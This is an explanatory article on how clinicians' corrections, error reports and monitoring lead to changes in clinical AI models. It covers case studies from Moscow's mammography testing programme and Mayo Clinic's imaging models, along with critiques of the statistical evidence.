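# How specialists' corrections reach clinical AI models: feedback, error reports and retraining

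## How a clinician's correction can change a model

Clinical AI models are programs that take in a scan, a laboratory result or a patient's record and give clinicians an output such as a probable diagnosis, a risk score, the outline of a tumour or a draft note. Developers train a model by running it on many past cases, each with a label (the answer attached to that case, such as "cancer" or "no cancer"). They adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs match the labels well enough. When hospitals then use the model on new patients, some of its answers are wrong, and the doctors, nurses and radiographers who work with it are often the first to notice.

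A clinical model does not change just because a clinician notices an error. A model in use is usually locked, which means that its parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A radiologist who deletes a false finding from a report corrects that report, but a locked model will return the same false finding if it gets the same image again. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), a review from Deakin University in Australia, points out that a system learns from overrides, where a clinician replaces the model's answer with their own, only if someone feeds them back into training. The correction loop is the path from a clinician noticing an error to a changed and re-tested model.

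### One missed nodule, six steps

A clinician's correction can change a model in six steps: someone notices the error, records it, checks it against a reference standard, finds the cause, changes the system, and tests and releases the change. An invented case shows what each step involves.

A hospital uses a model that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 1 for signs of lung cancer and flags every image that scores 0.50 or more. One woman's X-ray scores 0.31, so the model doesn't flag it. The radiologist examines it anyway and sees a small round shadow behind the heart.

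A clinician who disagrees with the model about a shadow on an image describes the shadow in her report, as she would have done without AI. The report serves the patient's care, but the developer will never see it. To help the developer, a record must also include the image, the model's score and version number, and the answer she thinks is right. Without the version number, nobody can tell a year later whether a newer release has already fixed the fault.

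A clinician who corrects a model may herself be mistaken. A blood vessel seen end-on can look like a nodule, so someone has to compare her reading with a reference standard, the answer used to judge the model. A CT scan can show whether there is a nodule, and a biopsy whether it is cancer, so the hospital has to know which of these questions the model was supposed to answer. For many tasks, no decisive test exists and experts disagree. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical guide for pathologists, lists the usual substitutes: a consensus of several experts, additional laboratory tests, or the patient's later outcome, if known.

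If the biopsy shows cancer, the model was wrong, but engineers can rarely tell why from a single miss. The training set may have held few nodules behind the heart. The hospital may have a new X-ray machine whose processing darkens that region, or the cut-off of 0.50 may be too high for small nodules in general. The model may also be performing exactly as its developer promised, since a model that finds nine in ten cancers will still miss one in ten. To tell these explanations apart, engineers need records of other cases like this one.

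The developer should choose a change that addresses the cause of the error, then test the new version on cases that weren't used to make the change. Rerunning the woman's X-ray proves little, because a model will usually get an image right if it has trained on it. The test set also needs plenty of ordinary cases that the old version handled well, to check that the new version hasn't become worse at them. The developer can then release the new version, subject to the rules on changing medical devices.

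### Four measures

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a model catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. In a test on 100 patients, 20 with cancer and 80 without, a model that flags 18 of the 20 cancer patients has a sensitivity of 18/20, or 90%. If it leaves 60 of the 80 healthy patients unflagged, its specificity is 60/80, or 75%. Both measures depend on the threshold, the score at which the model flags a patient. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 will make the model flag the missed nodule, along with every healthy person whose score lies in between.

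The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. If two patients with cancer score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

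The Dice score measures how closely two outlines match, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the model's outline of a tumour covers 100 pixels, the doctor's covers 80, and 72 pixels lie inside both, the Dice score is 144/180, or 0.80.

### What a clinician can hand back

The easiest correction to give is a click on "agree" or "disagree", which takes a second but doesn't record the reason for a disagreement. A radiologist who clicks "disagree" on a flagged nodule may mean that there is no nodule, that it is in the other lung, or that it is there but harmless. A corrected label is less ambiguous. If she changes "no nodule" to "nodule", for example, the developer can add the image and its new label to a training set.

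The other corrections a clinician can usefully make depend on the model's task. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, divide image models' tasks into classification (giving an image or region a diagnostic label), detection (locating an abnormality, typically with a box around it) and segmentation (tracing the outline of an organ or tumour). Correcting a classification takes only a new label, whereas a wrong segmentation needs a redrawn outline, which takes longer to produce but gives the developer far more detail, down to the pixel.

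When a model drafts text, the clinician edits the draft, and the difference between the two versions serves as the correction. This difference is ambiguous because doctors also edit for style or add things they know that the model had no access to. Free-text error reports are the hardest form of correction to turn into training data. A comment such as "It has missed nodules behind the heart since the new scanner arrived" doesn't label any particular scan, but it may be exactly what an engineer needs to find the cause.

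Other errors arise because the model relied on the wrong part of an image. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system for correcting these errors. Doctors see a heat map of the regions that most influenced the model's answer, and where the map is wrong, they draw a polygon around the region that should have counted. Retraining then penalises both wrong answers and mismatches between the heat map and the polygon. The team tested this on pleural thickening, a rare finding in a large public collection of chest X-rays. Retraining on 100 images marked by physicians raised the AUC from 0.613 to 0.675. Retraining on the same images without the polygons left it at 0.613, which suggests that the gain came from the polygons rather than the additional training. With only 50 marked images, the AUC reached 0.620.

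This is a modest gain on a weak model. Precision, the share of flagged images that truly show the finding, ended at 0.160, so about 84 of every 100 flags were still false. The labels used to check the flags came from software that had processed old radiology reports. Marking images also takes time. In a separate trial with images of the ear, six doctors spent a little over 20 seconds on each label, and one of them said he still did not want to spend much time on such work.

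### What can change in response

Retraining means changing a model's learned parameters with new or corrected cases. It can fix weaknesses that adjusting the model's settings cannot. But it is slow and expensive, and the developer must validate the model again. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it acquires new ones. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* lists these drawbacks along with the regulatory limits on frequent updates.

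Other remedies leave the parameters alone. The simplest is a new threshold, or some similar setting, and Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, show how much a setting can do. Seven NHS hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a commercial model that checks chest X-rays for 124 findings. The team compared three lists of findings that would move an X-ray up the queue for urgent reporting:

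| Findings on the list | Sensitivity for lung cancer | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 18, those most strongly associated with cancer | 90.8% | 90.0% |
| 41, all those rated high priority | 97.3% | 62.7% |
| 32, chosen by clinicians who had the data in front of them | 95.9% | 79.1% |

Every row uses the same model. The figures have weaknesses. Specificity depends on an assumed cancer rate of 1%, sensitivity covers only cancers for which the original radiology report had already noted an abnormality, and one author works for the vendor.

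A clinician's corrections can all be right and still give no reason to retrain the model. With the 32-finding list, the Manchester hospitals would find about one cancer in every 23 flagged X-rays, so a radiologist who sees no cancer in a flagged image will be right about 22 times out of 23. A log of her disagreements would make the model look very inaccurate, even though it was working as the hospitals had set it up to.

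A hospital can also change how a language model behaves by rewriting its prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request. The rewrite can be done in an afternoon and, as Hartsock and colleagues explain, a prompt guides the model's behaviour without modifying the model. A hospital could also change the routing rules that govern which cases reach a model, for example to stop sending it images from one troublesome scanner. As a last resort, the hospital can withdraw the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how hospitals evaluate and monitor these systems, cites one group whose remedies included new routing rules and the replacement of a model.

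### Drift and silent mode

A locked model stays the same after release, but patients, equipment and practice can change in ways that alter its performance. These changes are called drift. In the studies that El Arab and colleagues collected, sources of drift included shifts in the mix of patients, new laboratory assays and the COVID-19 period. One study found clinically meaningful drift with no obvious fall in overall performance. In such a case, a clinician's complaint about one kind of patient might well come before statistical monitoring detects a problem.

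Hospitals can look for problems before a model affects care by running it in silent mode, where it processes live cases but clinicians do not see its output. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe testing a model this way at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They had trained the model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on cases held back from the original data, but fell to 0.50 on 523 new kidneys in silent mode. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every new kidney as obstructed.

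The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Adding age and side as inputs brought the AUC to 0.51. Then the team noticed that the training images had been JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUC to between 0.84 and 0.85, before any new cases had been added to the training set. The team then retrained the model on the old and new cases together and tested it on a second silent batch of 711 kidneys, where the AUC reached 0.91 to 0.92. It is hard to say how much of that last improvement came from retraining, because the two batches held different patients. Most of the recovery came from changing the file format, and corrected labels would not have pointed directly to that problem.

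Clinicians never see the model's output in silent mode, so it cannot establish whether the tool saves them time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* notes. It also cannot show how clinicians will respond when the model is wrong.

### When the clinician goes along with the error

A model's error can be corrected only if someone notices it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) distinguishes omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, where they adopt a wrong output. The nodule behind the heart could easily have led to an omission error.

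One experiment measured commission errors, in which wrong advice overturns a correct estimate. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with advice from an AI system. The team put the rate of commission errors at about 7%. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger.

An earlier experiment with mammograms had far worse results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for their ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was fake, and the experimenters had made its first ten suggestions correct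 to build trust, so the result is better evidence of how far people can be misled than of how often it happens in a clinic.

The setup in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is closer to current tools. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and the model wrong matter most for a correction loop. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of them. They dropped it in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a citation supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where no citation seemed to support it.

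A hospital would probably have recorded those 17 lost answers as agreement with the model. Agreement is thus weak evidence that a model was right, and a developer who uses clinicians' final answers as labels may be training the model on its own mistakes.

### How common working loops are

Few published studies use experts' feedback to retrain a deployed medical model. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* covers studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 in which people intervene in a medical model after deployment. Of 3,466 records, 15 studies met its criteria. Ten let clinicians inspect or override the output but did not update the model. The other five, on subjects ranging from pneumonia and heart rhythm to personal nutrition, used experts' feedback to retrain the model.

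Even those five are weak evidence that hospitals are using such loops. One of them, CLARUS, is a prototype that its developers demonstrated on synthetic data and a kidney cancer dataset. In another, which involves a model that predicts the course of COVID-19, clinicians did their checking during development. However, the real number of loops may well be higher, because the review counts only papers and a company that retrains its product on customers' corrections doesn't need to publish one.

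El Arab and colleagues did a broader review, covering any evaluation of clinical AI after development, and searched up to February 2026. They included 18 studies from 1,214 records. Only a few followed a model in live use, and most came from high-income countries. Radiology was the most common field.

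## Mammography in Moscow: a model updated through outside testing and radiologists' feedback

One of the fullest published accounts of a correction loop in routine care comes from Moscow. Since 2020 the city's health department has tried out 52 AI models on nearly 14 million scans in the Moscow Computer Vision Experiment. One of them, the commercial product Celsus Mammography, looks for signs of breast cancer and gives each breast a score from 0 to 1. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows it through five versions, up to January 2023, when the city's compulsory health insurance began to pay for mammogram readings that use it.

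The model's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91 over those five versions, and the team credits the joint work of developers, testers and radiologists. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence that feedback caused it is much weaker.

### How the loop worked

Testers at the city's radiology research centre first ran a functional test on four mammograms, to screen out unfinished products before spending time measuring their accuracy. An expert radiologist found two faults. The output lacked a compulsory "For research purposes only" label, and the model marked its findings in colour, which is hard to see on the monochrome monitors radiologists use for mammograms. The developer fixed both faults.

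The accuracy test came next and used 100 mammograms, 50 from women with cancer and 50 from women without. Two radiologists had to agree on every label, and biopsies confirmed the cancers. To pass, a model needed an AUC of at least 0.81, the lower end of the range that the centre had measured for radiologists, and none of its results could fall more than 10% below the developer's claims. Celsus failed both requirements, with an AUC of 0.73 and a sensitivity of 62% against a claimed 72%. The testers sent the developer a report with recommendations. After a month of reworking, the second version scored exactly 0.81 and passed. It caught 34 of the 50 cancers, up from 31, and still cleared 42 of the 50 healthy women.

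From March 2021 to December 2022 the model read 593,261 live mammograms from 112 clinics and hospitals, each before a radiologist read it. Software logged every case in which the model returned nothing or analysed only some of the four images that make up a standard mammogram. An expert radiologist also reviewed a random sample of the model's output, 20 mammograms a month in 2021 and 80 a month in 2022. At the end of each month the developer received a report on the logged failures and the expert's reviews. Ordinary users could click "agree" or "disagree" at their workstations, and the centre passed those responses to the developer too.

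### What each update changed

| Version | When | Main changes | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | First accuracy test | Display faults fixed | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.15.0 | Before live use | More training data, new image processing, several new network components | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.16.0 | Month 9 of live use | Fibrocystic changes and BI-RADS categories added, more training data, new way of estimating probabilities | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
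| 0.17.0 | Month 15 | Skin thickening, inverted nipples, image quality and breast quadrants added, new architecture, more training data | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
| 0.18.0 | Before insurance cover began | Not reported | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

The radiologists' influence is clearest in version 0.16.0. They had asked for functions that suited their clinical work, so the developer added fibrocystic changes (a benign condition) to the findings the model reports and had it grade each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale on which 1 is normal and 5 is highly suggestive of cancer. These additions were new features rather than corrections of wrong answers.

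For each version, the testers chose the threshold that gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity, apparently using the same 100 test cases, which inflates both figures. Version 0.17.0 caught four more cancers than its predecessor but raised four more false alarms, so its overall accuracy stayed at 85% even though its AUC rose. The 85% and 93% in the last row are impossible with 50 women in each group, because each woman accounts for two percentage points. A few cases were probably missing from the fifth test, or the set had changed.

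The accuracy test was required only after changes to the model's architecture or main functions. When the developer corrected a coding error, the centre considered a retest unnecessary and relied on the monthly monitoring. That seems optimistic, given that a change in image file format left the kidney model in Toronto unable to rank cases.

### What became of 8,406 clicks

Thirty-three radiologists used the feedback button, and they gave 8,406 responses. They agreed with the model 6,661 times (79.2%) and disagreed 1,745 times (20.8%).

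The published evidence suggests that radiologists' feedback guided what the developer worked on, but there is no sign that these responses became training labels. Vasilev and colleagues treated them as a preliminary estimate of how often users agreed with the model. They set no pass mark and advised treating the responses as recommendations, because a radiologist's view is subjective. The training set grew in three of the updates, but the team does not say where the new cases came from. The developer could have labelled each "disagree" case with the BI-RADS category from the radiologist's report, but the team describes no such step. The request for a fibrocystic category could not have been made with a two-option button, so it must have come another way, perhaps through the expert's monthly reviews.

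The agreement rate is also a poor measure of accuracy. The responses cover about 1.4% of the live mammograms, and because responding was voluntary, radiologists may have picked unusual cases. The radiologists had also seen the model's answer before giving their own, so automation bias may have raised the rate.

Nobody checked the 1,745 disagreements against biopsies, so it is impossible to tell how many were the model's mistakes. A later study gives a rough idea of what such a check might find. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*, followed a rival product, Third Opinion Mammograms, through the same programme. Once the insurance scheme had adopted it, an expert reviewed every critical disagreement between the model and a radiologist over a BI-RADS category, which occurred in about 0.08% of mammograms. On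 average, the expert agreed with the radiologist in 50% of these cases and with the model in 32%. Although the monthly figures varied widely and the expert's opinion was itself the standard, a radiologist's objection was only moderately good evidence that the model was wrong.

### How much 100 cases can show

An AUC measured on 100 women is an estimate, and another 100 women would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. A widely used formula, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, calculates it from the AUC (A), the number of diseased cases (m) and the number of healthy ones (n):

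SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the approximate chance that two random diseased cases both score higher than one healthy case, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the approximate chance that one diseased case scores higher than two healthy ones. For an AUC of 0.81 with 50 diseased and 50 healthy cases, Q₁ is 0.681, Q₂ is 0.725, and the expression in square brackets is 4.73. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.04.

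The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.72 to 0.90. Celsus passed with a score exactly on the pass mark, so its true AUC was about as likely to be below the mark as above it. Although the test compares 2,500 pairs of women, a single hard-to-detect cancer appears in 50 of them.

The testers ran both versions on the same 100 women, which makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard set of cases lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. With a different 100 women for each version, the gain from 0.73 to 0.81 would have had a standard error of 0.067, nearly as large as the gain itself. If the chance errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, for instance, the standard error would fall to about 0.047. Calculating the actual standard error requires both versions' scores for every case. The testers had those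 scores but did not report a paired comparison.

The overall rise from 0.73 to 0.91 is about three standard errors even without accounting for pairing, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The individual steps are less certain, and the final fall from 0.94 to 0.91 could easily be noise.

Another study from the same centre shows how poorly a test of this size distinguishes between products. In *Comparison of artificial intelligence (AI) services for Breast Imaging-Reporting and Data System*, Vasilev, Mayorova and colleagues (2026) tested Celsus and two rivals on the same 100 mammograms, without revealing which result belonged to which product. When they counted only the top two BI-RADS grades as cancer, accuracy was 74%, 80% and 84%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On more than 81,000 mammograms from routine care, the same three products reached 77%, 93% and 84% respectively, so the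 product that came second on the small test came first in the clinics by nine percentage points. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because in the clinics each product analysed different women's mammograms and the team judged it against radiologists' reports instead of biopsies.

### Using the same test five times

Reusing the 100 cases creates a problem that pairing does not remove. The developer learns something about those particular women from every test, and keeping whatever raises the score will gradually fit the model to them. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest AUC. If chance moves each score independently, with a standard error of 0.04, the released version's measured AUC will be about 0.06 higher than its true AUC.

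That danger was smaller in Moscow, where the testers reported only five results and included the disappointing ones. A more serious worry is that the developer might have trained the model on the test cases. Kazarinova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Approach to a preparation of dataset combining digital mammographic images*, describe two sets of 100 Moscow mammograms that the programme used both to validate AI products and for "fine-tuning of AI services", which normally means further training. The Celsus study cites the collection they published from these two sets as its test set.

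This doesn't prove that Celsus trained on the images used to test it. The programme may have kept one set for tuning and another for testing, and Vasilev, Mayorova and colleagues call the test set closed, which suggests that developers could not see it at the time. However, three versions of Celsus scored higher on the Moscow test than their developer had claimed (0.91 against 0.857, 0.94 against 0.886 and 0.91 against 0.89), whereas models more often do worse on outside data. An easier test set could also explain these scores. The centre left out poor-quality images and any case on which its two radiologists disagreed, so the set probably contains few of the difficult mammograms that radiologists see in practice. Now that the images are public, any new product's good score on them will be hard to interpret.

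### Did the feedback cause the gains?

The developer removed coloured markings after testers objected to them and added BI-RADS categories at radiologists' request. The gains in accuracy are harder to trace to feedback, because each update that raised the AUC combined more training data with changes to the model's design, and the team never tested these separately. Most of the gain might have come from the extra mammograms, which a commercial developer would probably have collected anyway.

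There was also no comparison version of Celsus developed without the centre's reports, so there is no way to know how good the model would have become without them. Results for another model, Third Opinion Mammograms, suggest that a report on a model's failings does not guarantee a better next version. In seven successive tests on 100 cases, its AUC was 0.83, 0.78, 0.84, 0.89, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.92. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues acknowledge in their study of that model that they cannot attribute the overall gains to the updates alone.

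The results from live use are even harder to attribute to the model. The average share of mammograms with technical defects fell from 9.0% to 1.0%, which matters to radiologists who would otherwise get an incomplete analysis or none. But the causes of those defects included badly configured mammography machines, technicians' wrong settings and faults in the city's image archive, as well as the developer's errors. Some of the improvement may have come from clinics setting up their equipment properly. Equipment changes can also make results much worse. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a software upgrade to mammography equipment tripled a commercial model's recall rate (the share of women it would flag for more tests). Adjusting the threshold brought that rate down from 47.7% to 13.0%.

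The expert's scores for the model's output rose from 63.4 to 72.0 out of 100. Each score averages two marks, one for locating abnormalities and one for interpreting them. The marking scheme is unclear because the description of the method gives a false alarm 0, while the accompanying table gives it 0.25 and reserves 0 for missed abnormalities. With 80 mammograms a month, chance alone could shift a monthly score by several points.

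A bigger problem is that the expert began giving numerical scores only in January 2022, two months after version 0.16.0 arrived, so the scores can reflect the effect of just one documented update, version 0.17.0. The developer installed it in month 15 of monitoring, the same month another radiologist replaced the expert. Scores dipped in months 15 and 16, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute to the change of reviewer. They may be right, but a fault in the new version would have produced the same dip. Having both radiologists score the same 80 mammograms would have shown how much stricter the second one was.

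The people reporting the gains also had an interest in them. Two of the nine people who wrote *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* worked for Celsus. Both said they had no part in designing the study or in collecting, analysing or interpreting its data, though one helped to write the first draft. Most of the others worked for the centre that had devised the testing method under evaluation. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but the figures would be more convincing if an independent team confirmed them on new cases.

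Moscow had the data for a better test. Radiologists graded about 15,000 of the live mammograms as suspicious or highly suggestive of cancer, and the city's cancer registry had supplied biopsy results for the original test set. A new set of 500 women with cancer and 500 without would reduce the standard error to about 0.014 at an AUC of 0.81. Testing each old version and its replacement on those women's mammograms would show how the update changed performance, but separating the effect of feedback would still require a comparison group. The study did not record how many cancers radiologists found with the model's help, how many women they recalled, or how many cancers appeared between screenings, so the model's effect on patients remains unknown.

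### Testing only on past failures

The Moscow test had weaknesses, but it included cases that the old version had got right. A study of breast tissue under the microscope tested a retrained model without such cases. In *Towards Human-AI Collaboration System for the Detection of Invasive Ductal Carcinoma*, Han, Eldaly and Oyelere (2025) trained a model to recognise the most common type of breast cancer in patches of tissue 50 pixels square. It classified 93.65% of its test images correctly. They then took 40 test images that it had got wrong, half of them cancerous, added them to the training set with the right labels, and counted how many of those 40 the retrained model got right. They did this four times with different images, and the results were 28, 34, 31 and 30. The original model had got all 40 wrong each time, so they present this as a rise in accuracy from 0% to between 70% and 85%.

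The starting figure had to be 0% because the images were chosen from those the model had got wrong. Random guessing would have raised it to about 50%.

Almost any different model would look like an improvement on such a test. Suppose two models each misclassify 600 of 10,000 images and have 300 of those errors in common. Replacing the first model with the second fixes 300 errors and introduces 300 new ones. Accuracy on the first model's failures rises from 0% to 50%, while accuracy on all 10,000 images stays at 94%. Training the same network twice on the same data can produce two such models, because training usually involves random choices.

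It is also unclear which images the retrained model was tested on. Han and colleagues write in their method that they used the same 40 images they had added to its training set, but a diagram caption refers to 40 new ones. If the images were the same, the model still got 15% to 30% of them wrong after training on the answers. If they were new images that the old model had also failed on, the coin-toss problem remains.

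Han and colleagues did not report how the retrained model performed on a new, ordinary mix of images, so their results do not show whether retraining introduced new errors. The Moscow test could detect such errors, even with only 100 cases, because it included healthy women as well as women with cancer. Version 0.17.0 caught cancers that 0.16.0 had missed, but it also flagged four additional healthy women, whom a check limited to the missed cancers would not have included.

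## Mayo Clinic: tracing the causes of errors across 17 imaging models

In Moscow, testers and radiologists reported faults to outside companies, and only those companies could change their models. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, builds many of its own imaging models, so it can inspect and change the software itself when it receives a complaint. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic's radiology team monitors 17 of these models. Most of the faults the team traced were outside the models' learned parameters, so retraining would not have helped.

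### How staff report a fault

The 17 models together run more than 10,000 times a week. Twelve trace the outlines of organs, blood vessels or other structures, and five process images, for example by removing noise from CT scans. A model that measures body composition accounts for nearly four-fifths of the runs, while three others run three or four times a week. A routing program starts the runs by reading the tags that scanners attach to image files and sending matching images to the right model, whether or not a doctor will use the result.

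Radiologists review the output of four models in an image viewer with three buttons. "Accept" sends the result to the hospital's image archive, and "rework" sends it to imaging specialists, who correct the outline. Radiologists often press "reject" because the scan is too noisy to measure, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the model is at fault. Four other models outline structures for the 3D images and 3D prints that surgeons use to plan operations, and specialists check and repair these outlines before clinicians see them. Staff also review the output of the other nine models, but the hospital keeps no formal record of their judgments.

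Anyone who spots an error can file a fault ticket. Software sorts the tickets by severity, then IT staff gather details, compare what happened with what should have happened, and look for the root cause. Once they resolve the problem, they tell the person who reported it.

That reply may encourage further reports. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. One had found that colleagues who regularly hear what happened to their feedback give more of it, while others return to their old routine. Ten of the 16 were not yet monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage.

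Each Mayo model also has a yearly review, which combines run logs, tickets and users' opinions. One review covered AutoFuse, which aligns PET scans with CT or MRI scans. Users called it a huge timesaver, and their most common complaint was that it didn't work with more radiotracers, the radioactive substances that PET scanners detect. The team made supporting more of them a priority. As with the new categories in Moscow, the users wanted an extra function rather than a correction.

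### No output or a wrong output

Cook and colleagues separate technical failures from algorithmic ones. In a technical failure, the model produces nothing, perhaps because the computer ran out of memory. In an algorithmic failure, the model finishes running normally but its output is wrong or unhelpful, such as an outline in the wrong place.

Mayo's system detects when a program crashes and emails IT staff. A misplaced organ outline is harder for software to detect because the file is still valid. Checking the outline requires knowing where the organ really is, which is what the model was supposed to find. Mayo therefore relies on people to notice algorithmic failures.

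Automatic checks can find some errors. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026) ran three programs on the same brain scans and used disagreement between them as a warning. Each program gives every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) a probability of belonging to the hippocampus, and one measure of disagreement is the variance of the three probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the variance is about 0.003, but if they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.21. The check caught about 92% of failed outlines, but it flagged roughly 35 of every 100 scans, and about 20 of those were false alarms.

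In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a model that outlines 126 structures. Reviewing the 20% of structures with the most uncertain outlines caught 75% to 81% of the failures, but the method could not detect structures that the model had missed entirely. Checks like these could help a hospital decide which scans a specialist should look at first. The specialist would still be needed, particularly because several programs can make the same mistake.

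### The artery model

One of Mayo's models outlines the carotid arteries in the neck and the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. It frequently produced no output, so the specialists who normally repair its outlines filed tickets and then had to draw the arteries from scratch. Their median turnaround time was 44 minutes without an AI outline and 19 minutes with one. The missing outlines may not explain the whole difference, because the scans on which the model failed tended to be larger and might have taken longer anyway.

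Each ticket looked like a separate problem. The overall failure rate did not look alarming either, because its running average stayed below 5% even as the monthly rate climbed through much of 2024. Long-run averages respond slowly to recent changes, so if a model fails on 2% of scans for two years and then 10% for six months, its average over the whole period is only 3.6%. An average can also hide a fault that affects one type of scanner. In Britain, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), which the Royal College of Radiologists published, recommends monitoring performance across different scanners and being especially vigilant when new ones arrive.

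The team found the pattern at the model's 2024 annual review, when it pooled the failures and compared them with successful runs. It needed the successful runs because tickets record only failures. For example, if 60% of tickets come from one scanner, that suggests a problem only if the scanner produces much less than 60% of the scans.

Many failures involved new photon-counting CT scanners, which had a much higher failure rate than conventional scanners. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from what equal failure rates would produce, gave 2,799.70, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. This practically rules out chance, but the figure also increases with the number of scans, and the test can't identify a cause.

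The type of scanner did not fully explain the failures, because the model worked on some photon-counting scans. The team then compared image dimensions and slice thicknesses, and found that the failures were concentrated among scans with large images and thin slices. According to *Understanding Photon-Counting CT*, photon-counting scanners count individual X-ray photons and can use smaller detector pixels than conventional machines. One commercial scanner can produce slices 0.2 mm thick.

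Such scans can be very large. *Photon-Counting Computed Tomography Angiography of Carotid Arteries* includes a brain scan with images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, spaced 0.1 mm apart. At that spacing, 10 cm of the head takes 1,000 images, or about 1.05 billion voxels. With 512 × 512 images spaced 0.5 mm apart, it would take 200 images, or about 52 million voxels, a twentieth as many.

### A rule first, a new model later

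The immediate fix was a routing rule that stopped sending the artery model images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm. The program had often run for more than an hour on large scans before stopping, which is longer than a specialist typically takes to do the whole job by hand.

A rough calculation shows when a rule like this saves time. If specialists wait for the model to finish, a success saves them 25 minutes and a failure adds about 60 minutes to their work. Sending a group of scans to the model therefore wastes time overall if more than 29% of them (25/85) will fail.

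The team could have lowered the resolution of the images instead. Hémon and colleagues convert every scan to voxels of 1.5 × 1.5 × 2.0 mm before their model outlines it, but at that resolution the model could not reliably learn small structures such as the optic nerves. The same could easily happen with small arteries.

The routing rule reduced failures, but the model can't outline any more scans than before. Excluded scans no longer count as failures, though specialists still have to outline them themselves if no other suitable images are available. A falling failure rate is therefore poor evidence that the model has improved unless the hospital also reports how many scans it excluded.

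Leaving out unprocessed scans can also distort accuracy figures. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* followed a model that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Its sensitivity rose from 84.6% in one review to 90.9% in the next, but these figures exclude scans the model had not analysed, 13 of 59 in the first review and 6 of 46 in the second. If clots were as common in those scans as in the rest, the model found about 66% of all clots in the first review and 79% in the second. The study suggests that the model may have adapted to feedback, but with so few scans, chance is at least as good an explanation for the higher sensitivity.

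Mayo's longer-term remedy was a new artery model. The developers had trained the old one only on scans from conventional machines, and photon-counting scanners produce images that differ in contrast as well as dimensions. Cook and colleagues don't report how well the new model performs.

### Models that stopped running

Two other models stopped running, so clinicians had no output to correct. The team noticed this from a weekly email of run counts and from control charts, which compare each week's count with limits calculated from earlier years.

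One of them maps bundles of nerve fibres in the brain and normally runs about 29 times a week. The text description attached to the relevant MRI scans had changed, so the routing rule no longer matched them. IT support staff ran the model on request until the team updated the rule. The other model outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. Its images still had the expected description, but changes to the hospital's computer systems had stopped them from reaching the model. The team learned that an alternative model was already in use elsewhere in the hospital, so it retired this one.

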